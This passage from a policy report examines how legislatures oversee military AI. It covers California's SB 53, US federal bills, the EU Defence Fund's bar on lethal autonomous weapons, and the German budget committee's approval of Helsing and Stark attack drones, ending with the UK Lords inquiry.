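### California: duties on the developer

A US state cannot regulate the armed forces, but it can regulate companies that supply them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest of these developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. These duties apply to a model sold to the public even if the developer also sells it to the Pentagon.

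The act still has a kind of national-security exclusion, because its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government. A lab must therefore assess whether a terrorist could use its model to make a biological weapon, but not whether the Pentagon's lawful use of the model could cause mass casualties. The lab may also black out parts of its published documents to protect national security. It initially decides for itself what the exclusion covers and what to black out, though the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

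From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year. These reports may show that frontier models are failing in some way, but are unlikely to show whether a failure happened in military use.

Congress has considered overriding such laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests that the ban could reach state laws on frontier developers. The ban has not become law. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major federal proposals would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the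 newsletter Transformer.

| Rule | Test for exclusion | Who decides | Duty that remains | Report to a legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Purpose | Each government | International law and respect for democratic institutions | None |
| Council of Europe treaty, defence | Subject matter | Each government | None in the treaty | None |
| South Korea | Purpose ("solely") | The government, by decree | None in the act | Committee sees the decree, not the systems |
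| Italy | User and purpose | The listed bodies at first | Constitutional rights and some principles | Committee gives an opinion on the intelligence regulation |
| US federal guidance | Type of system | The agency that runs it | Pentagon and intelligence agencies' own policies | None under the guidance |
| California | Lawful federal activity | The developer at first | Developer's other duties | Yearly incident summary from 2027 |

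### Three federal bills and the military customer

None of the three federal proposals is law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three focus on the developer, as California does, so a lab would have duties for a general model that the Pentagon also buys, unless the final text exempts military customers. It is harder to say whether those duties would cover models that a lab builds only for the armed forces.

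Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes it as a risk-based framework for development and deployment, so it could apply before a model has any customers. Under the bill as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Such an order could cut off a model that the Pentagon already uses. NSPM-11 would not prevent that, because it stops companies and adversaries, but not other government departments, from disabling a system. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

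Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A lab that installs a model on a classified military network and offers it to nobody else could argue that it has not released the model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering a lab's military work because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before the lab knows who will buy it. The draft would also make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. After a mistaken strike, however, a lab would probably rely on the protection American courts give contractors that follow government specifications.

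Even an evaluator inside an AI lab would see only part of a military system. The cameras, data and staff procedures that the army adds later also affect how often a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and a regulator that oversees AI developers would have no reason to test them.

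## The European Parliament: funding military AI research with little say over its use

The European Parliament co-wrote the AI Act and accepted its military exclusion, so the Act gives Parliament no power over military AI. But Parliament votes on the EU budget, part of which pays for research on weapons and military software.

Parliament's power over defence depends on which part of the EU treaties applies. It passes laws on research and industry jointly with the Council, and the two adopt the yearly budget. Governments decide security and defence policy in the Council, mostly by unanimity. Article 36 of the Treaty on European Union only requires the EU's foreign policy chief to consult Parliament on the main choices, keep it informed and see that its views are properly considered. Members can question the Council, send it recommendations and hold two debates a year. They cannot block a military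 operation, and the treaty bars the EU budget from paying for one.

The member states also command the forces and buy most of the weapons. The European Parliament's yearly resolution, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), puts their defence spending in 2025 at an estimated EUR 381 billion. The European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research and development, has EUR 9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027. This comes to about EUR 1.35 billion a year, or roughly a third of one per cent of what the governments spend. But the Fund pays for early work, when developers decide what a system will do on its own.

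### How the Defence Fund pays for an AI project

Suppose companies from three countries want EU funding to develop software that keeps a group of drones flying together after jamming has cut the radio link. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the European Defence Fund, the topic must first appear in the Fund's work programme for the year. The Commission drafts this programme, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on it. If the committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the draft. Parliament has no vote, but under the EU's general rules on such committees it can see the drafts and object that one exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but may keep it.

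The companies then answer a call for proposals, and the Commission scores their bid on six criteria, among them innovation, competitiveness and Europe's independence from foreign suppliers. Human control of weapons is not one of the criteria, but it comes up in a separate ethics check, which a project must pass before the Commission signs the funding agreement. Finally, the same committee of officials votes on the awards.

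*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), written in a personal capacity by a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, describes how the ethics check works. Applicants first assess their own project. If it uses AI, they must state which functions of the weapon will run automatically or autonomously, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For decision-support systems, they must explain how humans will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. The Commission screens these answers with the help of independent experts and examines a project more closely if it raises serious ethical issues. It must reject ethically unacceptable proposals, and it can write conditions into the funding agreement for sensitive ones.

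The check is broader than what most weapons research faces, but Parliament takes no part in it. The Commission recruits the experts through defence ministries, research institutes, universities and the defence industry, and does not publish their names. It gives the list of experts to the committee of officials once a year. Secrecy may protect experts who handle classified proposals, but it also keeps members of Parliament from judging how independent the experts are.

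In its January 2026 resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare*, the European Parliament encouraged the Fund to keep supporting AIR-D-EPE, a project to advance AI for the autonomous operation and navigation of drones. The resolution does not state the project's budget. Navigation software does not choose whom to attack, so it can pass the ethics check without raising the hardest questions, although an army could later install it on an armed drone.

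The resolution gives amounts for the Eurodrone, a large remotely piloted aircraft that is mainly an aerospace project. The EU contributed EUR 98 million in 2020 and EUR 100 million in 2024. France, Germany, Italy and Spain launched the programme with a contract worth EUR 7.1 billion for 60 drones, so the EU's share is less than 3 per cent. The project is late, and in their resolution members could do little more than "deplore" the delay.

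### The bar on funding autonomous weapons

Parliament's clearest success is a sentence in Article 10(6) of the European Defence Fund's regulation. The Fund may not pay for work on lethal autonomous weapons that would strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the decision to attack. Csernatoni and Reykers (2021), in *The Role of National Parliaments in EU Defense*, credit the Greens/European Free Alliance group in Parliament with securing this ban.

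According to Turek, the Commission's original proposal mentioned such weapons only in a recital, which said that funding for them should depend on developments in international law. Parliament moved the issue into the binding text. Its first version covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text is narrower. It requires only that human control be possible, applies only to strikes against humans, and leaves room to fund early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The table gives plausible readings of the wording for some examples, but no court has interpreted the clause.

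| Project | Does the bar apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks people, with no way for an operator to intervene | Yes | No possibility of human control |
| The same drone with an optional mode in which an operator approves each strike | Probably not | Human control is possible, even if the army switches it off |
| Loitering munition that attacks unmanned radars | Probably not | The strike is not against humans |
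| Loitering munition that attacks tanks | Unclear | The target is a vehicle, but it has a crew |
| System that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | No | Defensive countermeasure |
| Decision-support system that proposes people as targets | Probably not | A human decides on the strike |

A project that the ban does not cover must still pass the ethics check, so the Commission could reject the second drone on ethical grounds, but the regulation does not require it to.

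All 27 governments voted for the regulation. Turek sees this as significant because some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks on autonomous weapons. The vote matters less than this suggests, because governments can still use national money to develop weapons that the Fund will not support. But it does show that they consider the term workable in a legal text, which some had disputed. Turek also infers that lawmakers did not think existing law was enough, since the Fund already excluded weapons that international law prohibits. It is less clear how the Commission applies the term, and Turek recommends that officials who run the Fund explain this in the international talks.

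The bar will also disappear unless new legislation repeats it. The Fund's regulation runs to the end of 2027, and the Commission has proposed to repeal it and move defence research into a new European Competitiveness Fund. Parliament legislates on that proposal too, which is one of the few ways it can still bind governments on autonomous weapons.

### What Parliament learns about the results

The Commission reports to Parliament every year on the Fund's progress, using indicators listed in an annex to the European Union regulation. These cover participating companies, patents, projects that fill military gaps, and jobs, but not how many projects involved autonomous functions or how many failed the ethics check. The Commission can change the indicators. Parliament can veto a change within two months, but it cannot impose an indicator of its own without new legislation.

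The regulation also required an interim evaluation, including of how the ethics procedures had worked up to July 2024. A final evaluation is due by the end of 2031, four years after the Fund's last budget year. The EU's Court of Auditors can also examine the accounts.

Access to technical results depends on the type of project. Companies own the results of research they carry out with grants, but must give EU institutions free access to them to monitor EU policies. Parliament is an EU institution, so it could try to use this rule, but it would have to justify the request, and classification might still prevent access. The regulation contains no such right for development projects, which receive two thirds of the money.

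National governments get more information than the Parliament does. Each research project produces a special report on its tests, results and possible military uses, which national authorities may read in confidence. They may use it only for purposes connected with their armed forces or security and intelligence services. A defence ministry could cite this restriction to refuse its own parliament a copy.

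### Defence loans without Parliament's vote

On 27 May 2025 the Council adopted Security Action for Europe (SAFE), under which the EU borrows up to EUR 150 billion and lends it to member states for arms purchases. That is almost sixteen times the Defence Fund's seven-year budget. Parliament had no vote on SAFE because the Commission based it on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause that leaves the decision to the Council.

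Parliament's legal affairs committee unanimously recommended going to court. Eunews (2025) reported that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said Parliament appreciated the scheme's content and objected only to the procedure. On 20 August Parliament decided to sue the Council. It asked the Court of Justice to keep the scheme in effect during the case, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note by the Council of the European Union's legal service, lists the action as case C-560/25.

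The Commission maintains that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis" for the scheme, as the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, put it, according to Eunews. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the scheme as part of a trend of using emergency powers without Parliament, which began in the pandemic and grew stronger in the energy crisis. Chieze notes in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE* that the scheme's aims resemble those of ordinary industrial policy, where Parliament would have had a vote. She sees the use of Article 122 as part of a wider EU move towards governing by emergency measures in response to the war in Ukraine, and expects the Court to uphold the scheme.

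The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. Meanwhile, the EU completed the first round of loans in October 2026 by approving EUR 5.4 billion for Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026), so even a ruling in Parliament's favour would come too late for it to shape these loans. Based on national plans, the Commission provisionally expects EUR 7 billion of the scheme to go to drones and counter-drone systems. If Parliament had co-written the rules, it could have pressed for a condition on autonomous weapons, as it did for the Defence Fund. It can still do so in ordinary legislation, such as the draft law for a new defence innovation programme that its members backed at committee stage in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026).

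### Resolutions from 2018 to 2026

Parliament can also adopt non-binding resolutions on any military question. In September 2018 it called for an international ban on developing, producing and using weapons that can strike without meaningful human control, and for the member states to agree on a common position and start negotiations. The resolution passed by an "overwhelming majority", according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against “killer robots”*.

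The next major text was a report by Gilles Lebreton, a French member, which Parliament adopted on 20 January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* summarises its main demands. The EU should have a strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, AI should only assist human decisions, and operators must be able to correct or switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A human must always decide whether to select a target and use lethal force. This is stricter than the Defence Fund's rule, which requires only that human control be possible.

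Of the members who voted for or against the report, 43 per cent opposed it, though Tigner calls the vote overwhelming. The total does not show how many of them objected to the passages on weapons, because the report also covered civilian uses of AI by public authorities. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament again asked for negotiations on a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

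On 22 January 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on drones by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member from the conservative ECR group, led the work on it. Most of its 327 paragraphs deal with production, procurement, training and cooperation with Ukraine. Members asked the European Defence Fund to finance research on "AI autonomy", wanted European industry to adopt swarm technology, and recommended that armies include drone strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles". They cited Ukrainian drones that had identified and attacked military targets autonomously as a reason to promote AI in the European drone industry.

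The European Parliament resolution contains limits. It warns that fully autonomous drones could make swarm attacks and targeted assassinations more likely. It asks member states to keep a "human-in-the-loop" so that people retain meaningful control over lethal force, and calls for a framework on the responsible use of defence technology, with advice from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. But it also says that drone funding should depend exclusively on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Taken literally, that would exclude the ethics check that Parliament wrote into law.

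The principle of meaningful human control appears in all these texts, but the proposed remedy has changed. In 2018 and 2021 members wanted to prohibit a class of weapons. In 2026 they wanted Europe to build more autonomous systems and asked governments to control how armies use them. The most likely reason is the war in Ukraine, which showed members what drones can do and how far Europe lagged behind. However, the drones resolution leaves out the earlier call for a ban but does not withdraw it, and one would not expect such a call in a text about military readiness.

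The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) responds to about thirty of the resolution's paragraphs, mainly on industry, funding, raw materials and infrastructure. It does not respond to the paragraph on human control, the proposed framework on responsible use, or the request for binding EU rules on military drone operations with ethical safeguards. The Commission had some excuse for not answering the paragraph on human control, which was addressed to the member states, but less for not answering the request for binding rules, which members of Parliament had addressed to the Commission itself.

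### National parliaments and the gap between two levels

The main argument for leaving scrutiny to national parliaments is that national governments make the important decisions. They command the troops, buy the weapons and vote in the Council, and they answer to their own parliaments. Some of those parliaments have powers the European Parliament lacks, such as the German parliament's vote on large contracts. Csernatoni and Reykers agree that relying on the European Parliament alone would be unrealistic.

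The Fund's rules give members of national parliaments some chances to question a project. Before the Fund pays for a prototype, at least two countries must state that they intend to buy the product or use the technology. The Fund normally covers only 20 per cent of a prototype's cost, and at most 55 per cent with all bonuses, so governments or companies must pay the rest. A member can ask the ministry why it supports the project and what the weapon will do without an operator.

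The opposing argument is that neither national parliaments nor the European Parliament oversees joint programmes adequately. Csernatoni and Reykers point out that national parliaments differ widely in their access to classified information and their right to question defence officials. Several committees may share responsibility for an EU programme, and studying one rarely helps members win elections. Many members also lack the staff to understand technical files. Csernatoni and Reykers call the resulting oversight "scattershot at best". Defence has become far more prominent in national politics since they wrote in 2021, but that alone does not give members more expertise or access to EU files.

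The gap is widest for early research. The Defence Fund can pay the full cost of a research project, so no national parliament needs to approve money for it, and the European Parliament does not vote on individual projects. Since December 2025, a government has also been able to cover the whole cost of a prototype by moving some of its EU regional funding into the Fund. A consortium might, for example, design targeting software that gives the operator ten seconds to veto a strike. The Commission and its experts may discuss that choice during the ethics check. A national committee may first hear of the software years later, when its ministry wants to buy the finished product and changing the design would be expensive.

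In December 2025, members of the European and national parliaments met in Brussels to discuss the future of European defence, including support for Ukraine, deterrence, duplication and recruitment, according to the European Parliament's *SEDE ICM on 'The Future of European Defence'* (2025). Csernatoni and Reykers found that an older, similar conference on foreign and security policy served mainly for discussion and drew few participants. They propose that the European Parliament's defence committee, then a subcommittee, hold regular conferences on specific programmes and bring in outside experts. This would need no treaty change. National members could learn about a project while the Fund was still paying for it, then question the minister whose officials had voted for it in the Fund's programme committee.

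## Germany: a budget committee that votes on drone contracts

The German defence ministry needs the consent of the budget committee of the Bundestag, the national parliament, to sign a contract worth more than EUR 25 million. In February 2026 the committee voted under this rule on Germany's first purchase of attack drones. It approved the purchase but limited how much the ministry could spend. Because the committee could have refused, the case is a good test of what prior approval can do about a weapon that depends heavily on software.

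### How a contract reaches the committee

The rule dates from 1981, when the threshold was 50 million marks and the cost of the Tornado combat aircraft had run far over plan. It is not in the German constitution. It binds the ministry but not the supplier, so a contract signed without a vote would probably still be valid. But the same committee reviews the defence budget every year and can freeze individual budget lines, so a minister has little to gain from ignoring it. In its press release *Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, the defence ministry (BMVg) calls the committee's decisions the basis for drawing on the money.

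The defence ministry negotiates the contract, and the finance ministry sends it to the committee as a "25-million submission". One member from each of the five parliamentary groups prepares the vote. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the agenda for 25 February, lists the same five members for all six defence contracts. Two were for loitering munitions, and the others were for a naval missile, thermal imagers and work on the NH90 helicopter. The agenda also included a former chancellor's office, aid for shipping and energy subsidies for care homes.

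Most submissions carry the lowest German secrecy marking, "for official use only", so members can read them but not publish them. The defence committee's agenda for 8 July 2026, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), shows that it discusses the same papers. Defence committee members usually know more about weapons, but the ministry needs the budget committee's vote.

Members sometimes have little time to prepare. The February agenda came out six days before the sitting. On 7 July 2026 the committee added sixteen contracts above the threshold to the next day's agenda, including one to build new frigates, according to the Bundestag's *2. Änderungs-/Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2026). Some members may have had the papers earlier, but few could have studied all sixteen overnight. The workload is also growing because spending is rising while the threshold stays the same. Germany reported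 EUR 124.7 billion of defence spending for 2026, a quarter more than the year before, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*.

In November 2025 the Bundestag held a hearing on a bill to speed up military procurement, but the €25 million threshold for submitting contracts to the budget committee is still in place. On 4 November 2026 the committee had seven such submissions before it, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026).

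### Two contracts for attack drones

The committee had helped start the purchase it later examined. It ordered a first strike-drone capability for 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr's 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. In April 2025 the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, bought test drones from two young German companies. Helsing, based in Munich, makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone that takes off from a catapult and has AI-based guidance for areas without GPS. Stark Defence, based in Berlin, makes the larger Virtus, which takes off vertically and, according to the company, has a range of over 130 kilometres (STARK, 2026).

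The ministry wanted to place an initial order for EUR 536 million of drones under framework agreements worth EUR 4.3 billion, according to *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News. Helsing's agreement was capped at EUR 1.46 billion and Stark's at EUR 2.86 billion, more than ten times Stark's first order.

On 25 February the budget committee approved the first orders, worth about EUR 270 million each for Helsing and Stark Defence. The orders made up two thirds of the EUR 810 million that, according to Wall's *Germany Advances Loitering Munitions Buy; NH90, ESSM Upgrades*, the committee released that day. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the orders at 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus drones. That is roughly EUR 63,000 per HX-2 and EUR 123,000 per Virtus if the price covers only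 the drones. The German brigade in Lithuania will get them first.

The committee attached conditions through a *Maßgabebeschluss*, a resolution that ties its approval to requirements on the ministry. News reports agree that the resolution contains a limit of EUR 1 billion per firm and a duty to report, but they disagree about orders below the limit:

- Only orders above EUR 1 billion need a new vote, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).
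- DroneXL, a trade site that draws on Reuters, also has the new vote apply only above the limit, but counts the two firms together, with a threshold of EUR 2 billion.
- Großwald reports that the ministry must return for every order.
- The ministry must report back before members approve further purchases, according to a dpa story in StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*, which fits any of these versions.

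Table.Media's version is the most likely, because Reuters quoted from the members' proposal and reported much the same rule. Large orders below the limit might still come back to the committee under the general rule. In July, for example, its agenda listed separate orders for trucks and trailers from existing framework contracts. If drone orders below the limit do not come back, the ministry can spend another EUR 730 million with each firm, nearly three times the first order, before members vote again.

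Even so, the committee cut the planned total by more than half. In their proposal, quoted by Reuters, the members warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control.

### Price, performance and Peter Thiel

Before the vote, the public debate was mostly about whether the drones worked. In German trials in October 2025, all 17 HX-2 test flights succeeded, according to DroneXL, while the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts in trials with British and German forces. Stark says its tests with the Bundeswehr demonstrated accuracy and reliability. The two firms received first orders of equal size.

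Results from Ukraine were worse for Helsing. Tobias Pflüger collected the press reports for IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist research group. The newspaper *Welt* reported that one Ukrainian unit hit or nearly hit its target in about 40 per cent of its missions, and that almost a fifth of its drones crashed at launch or went down because of jamming or defects. Bloomberg, citing a Bundeswehr presentation, reported that the HX-2 tested in Ukraine lacked the AI components meant to let it fly without a pilot. Helsing replied that the first documented hit rate was encouraging and that it was too early to judge. The Bundeswehr has had both drones modified, so the Ukrainian results are only a rough guide to how Germany's versions will perform.

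Members therefore approved weapons that were still unproven. Stark's deliveries depend on successful qualification, the tests that show a product meets the contract. In September 2026 the Bundeswehr apparently completed its first test campaign with live strikes, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), and it expects at least 25 per cent of the drones to hit their targets in combat. That figure helps in judging the price, but it does not show what the other drones hit.

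The other dispute concerned Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir, supports President Trump and owns part of Stark. Sebastian Schäfer, the Green member who helped prepare the vote, demanded details of Stark's owners and suggested that the company replace Thiel with another investor. In a confidential report to members, the ministry described Thiel as a passive minority shareholder. Stark said his stake was below 10 per cent and carried no special voting rights. The Greens objected but did not block the deal, and the members' proposal for the cap did not mention Thiel.

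The argument about Thiel was partly about control of a weapon, because an investor with influence over the supplier might affect its software or withhold support. Committee members can examine that risk by checking share registers and voting rights. Autonomy is harder for them to examine, because they need to know what the software does in particular situations.

### Did anyone ask about autonomy?

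Pflüger argues that a historic change in weapons received hardly any political debate. Ethical criteria were central when Germany debated arming its drones in 2020 and 2021, but by 2026, he writes, nobody talked about them any more. As far as press reports show, he is right about the public debate. But he wrote just before the vote, and the committee meets in private, so outsiders cannot know whether members raised autonomy. The conditions are better evidence of members' priorities, and all the reported ones concern money.

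The ministry considered a new debate unnecessary because an operator controls loitering munition continuously, which in its view made the munition comparable to weapons that armies had used for years. It set out this position in February 2024 in *Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, the federal government's reply to a written question. According to the reply, the munition attacks a target only after an operator has released it. The ministry rejects weapons that are entirely beyond human control and applies the principle of human control to all Bundeswehr weapons, including future ones with autonomous functions. It had completed a study on loitering munition in November 2023 but had not sent it to the Bundestag.

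Jamming weakens this argument. Bloomberg reported that jamming near the front in Ukraine had cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. Without that link, an operator cannot control the drone or call off the attack. Depending on its programming, the drone might break off, fly on to the target the operator chose, or look for another one. Looking for another target would break the ministry's own principle, but flying on might not, because an operator released the attack. A software update could change a drone that breaks off into one that flies on, so members would need to ask about this more than once.

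Some members did ask about AI in writing. In January 2025, the government answered questions about Helsing's AI drones for Ukraine in *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (Bundesregierung, 2025). Otten, Hemmelgarn and colleagues (2026) asked a broader set of questions in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* on 17 March 2026, almost three weeks after the vote. All the questioners belonged to the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. One of their concerns was that insisting on human control could weaken Germany's defence against drone swarms, so they were not simply seeking tighter limits.

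Asked whether the Bundeswehr demands the source code from makers such as Helsing, the government replied only that it makes contractual provision for key technologies (Bundesregierung, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, 2026). It added that it influences the training of the AI through its contracts and that the training data stay on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. It would not say in general who is responsible if a software error leads to an attack on civilians, saying that this depends on the case.

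Another question was how Germany prevents software updates abroad from making a German-developed drone fully autonomous. The government pointed to export licences, which it grants case by case according to the intended use in the receiving country. But it grants a licence before the export, and an update may come years later.

The members also asked how the Bundestag could decide on the rules of engagement and not just on the budget. The government pointed to the Bundestag's vote on every armed deployment and to the ministry's AI policy, a document of 46 pages plus annexes that sets rules for lawful and responsible use. The ministry will review those rules as needed, with no fixed schedule.

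These answers show that the government relies on the contracts for access to code and influence over training. The budget committee is the only parliamentary body that votes on those contracts. A member who wanted precise answers would have had more leverage on 24 February, when the ministry still needed the committee's vote, than in March.

### Rheinmetall and the purchases that followed

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, was not part of the February deal because it had no working demonstrator during the Bundeswehr's tests. At the end of March the ministry asked the committee to approve a framework for Rheinmetall's drones as well, worth up to EUR 2.4 billion, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026) and Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026). Tassev, who draws on Reuters and the magazine *Spiegel*, reported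 that the first order was to cost about EUR 300 million, including ground stations, and that Rheinmetall would train the soldiers at first. The committee apparently planned the same limit of EUR 1 billion, and *Spiegel* expected it to agree.

A week before the planned vote, *Spiegel* also reported that members had not yet received prices or quantities. Reuters cited prices from a finance ministry submission the same day, so the submission may only just have reached the committee. Either way, members had about a week to consider a framework worth billions.

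The ministry also skipped the usual development and testing cycles to save time. Soldiers and the companies are to test and improve the drones together after delivery. This is a reasonable way to buy a product that changes every few months, but it means that members vote before most of the test results exist. If the tests show that the software often confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, the committee will already have approved the contract and can only refuse a later order.

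The committee has since approved other drones. In October 2026 it approved four projects, including a framework for the A1 Falke, an interceptor that catches other drones with a net, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt 4 Rüstungsvorhaben* (2026). It approved six of the seven submissions listed for 4 November, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026). Those approvals released almost EUR 1.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). The seventh submission may have moved to a later sitting.

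The method the committee used in February has spread too. Großwald calls resolutions with conditions the committee's default instrument and describes them as a way to test each order against the framework's original prices and quantities. Such a test would not reveal a change in what the weapon does unless the change also affected the price.

### Does a vote on cost reach a software upgrade?

A software upgrade can require a vote by the budget committee if it costs more than EUR 25 million. The committee's agenda for 25 February included one such upgrade, a contract amendment for "Software Release 3" of the NH90 helicopter.

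The drone contracts are different because they contain an innovation clause. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to use the clause to keep the drones' technology current for years. New software under this clause would probably need no new contract. The table gives the likely result for several changes, based on the general rule and the reported conditions.

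| Change after the first approval | New vote in the budget committee? |
|---|---|
| Orders that take one firm above EUR 1 billion | Yes |
| Separate software contract above EUR 25 million | Yes |
| Separate software contract below EUR 25 million | No |
| New types of target added under the innovation clause | Probably not |
| A setting that lets the drone finish its attack without a radio link | Probably not |

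The cap gives members some indirect control over such changes, because the ministry must return to the committee before it can spend more than EUR 1 billion with a firm, and members can then ask what the software does now. According to Tassev, the committee set the cap partly because new defences or tactics can make a drone obsolete within months. Members treated this as a financial risk, since the ministry might be left with thousands of useless drones. A drone that improves quickly poses a different problem because it may gain functions that members never considered.

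The committee could attach a condition about a drone's functions as easily as one about money. It could require the ministry to report before accepting software that adds a type of target or changes what the drone does when it loses contact. The ministry would object that voting on every update would leave soldiers with outdated drones, which is a strong argument in a war. Requiring the ministry to notify members, without waiting for a vote, would avoid most of the delay. The information would probably be secret, but members already work with restricted submissions. Expertise is a harder problem, because the same five members prepare the votes on drones, frigates and truck trailers.

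### The Netherlands and an earlier say

Dutch members of parliament can influence a large purchase before there is a contract to approve. The defence ministry writes to them at several stages, starting when it sets out the military need, and they can debate each letter. *The Role of EU National Parliaments in Defence Affairs* (Mölling and von Voss 2015), a questionnaire study by the German institute SWP, rated a parliament's procurement powers as strong if it could influence details such as the technical requirements or the choice of supplier. A vote on contracts above a certain value earned only a weak or medium rating.

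By that standard, the parliaments of Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands had strong powers. Eight others had medium powers, nine had weak ones and six had no role. Germany's parliament was not rated strong, even though its committee can stop a purchase. The ratings are more than ten years old and cover only formal rights. But the distinction matters for AI because a parliament that debates requirements can ask what a drone should do without an operator while the ministry can still change the specification cheaply.

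But an early debate does not guarantee a different answer. The AfD members who questioned the German government in 2024 described the Dutch decision in 2021 to buy loitering munitions. The Dutch government classed them as ammunition rather than drones, and argued that humans keep meaningful control because an operator can still call off an attack after it begins. The German government had made much the same argument in 2009. In both countries, the argument depends on a radio link that works until the last seconds.

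## The United Kingdom: committees that inquire but cannot block

The House of Commons approves the defence budget every year as a few large totals called Estimates, and the Ministry of Defence decides what to buy within them. No committee votes on contracts as the German budget committee does, so members have to learn about purchases in other ways. Cross-party select committees take evidence and make recommendations, and the government normally replies within two months. The independent National Audit Office audits the ministry's accounts and reports to Parliament on value for money, usually after the ministry has committed the money. Members can also put written questions to ministers, or ask the Speaker for an urgent question, which, if granted, brings a minister to the chamber that day.

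Select committees cannot stop a purchase. They can ask the Ministry of Defence for papers but cannot force it to hand them over. Only the whole House can do that, by a majority vote for a motion called a humble address. By convention the Commons also debates military action in advance, but the convention does not cover what the forces buy.

### The Lords inquiry and the ministry's reply

The fullest British inquiry into military AI came from the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, which set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the committee examined the ethics of autonomous weapons, including their reliability, the risk that they escalate a conflict, and their compliance with international law. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group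 that gave evidence to the committee.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It accepted that AI could make weapons more accurate and reduce casualties. But according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, it wanted the government to seek "democratic endorsement" and give Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons. The ministry had described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee concluded that this was not yet true. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called the conclusions "hardly radical" and noted that the members all came from the core of the political and security establishment. The members who criticised the ministry's openness therefore had no obvious hostility to it.

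The Conservative government of the time replied in February 2024 with the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The table compares the main recommendations with that reply and with what the ministry has published since, chiefly *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on responsible AI. The ministry may have done more in private.

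| Lords recommendation | Reply, February 2024 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused | No definition in the 2025 report |
| Publish yearly spending on AI | No commitment, but a promise to look for better figures | No total in the 2025 report |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews of AI weapons work, and set thresholds for a new review | New review after a material change, but no threshold | The 2025 report does not cover weapons reviews |
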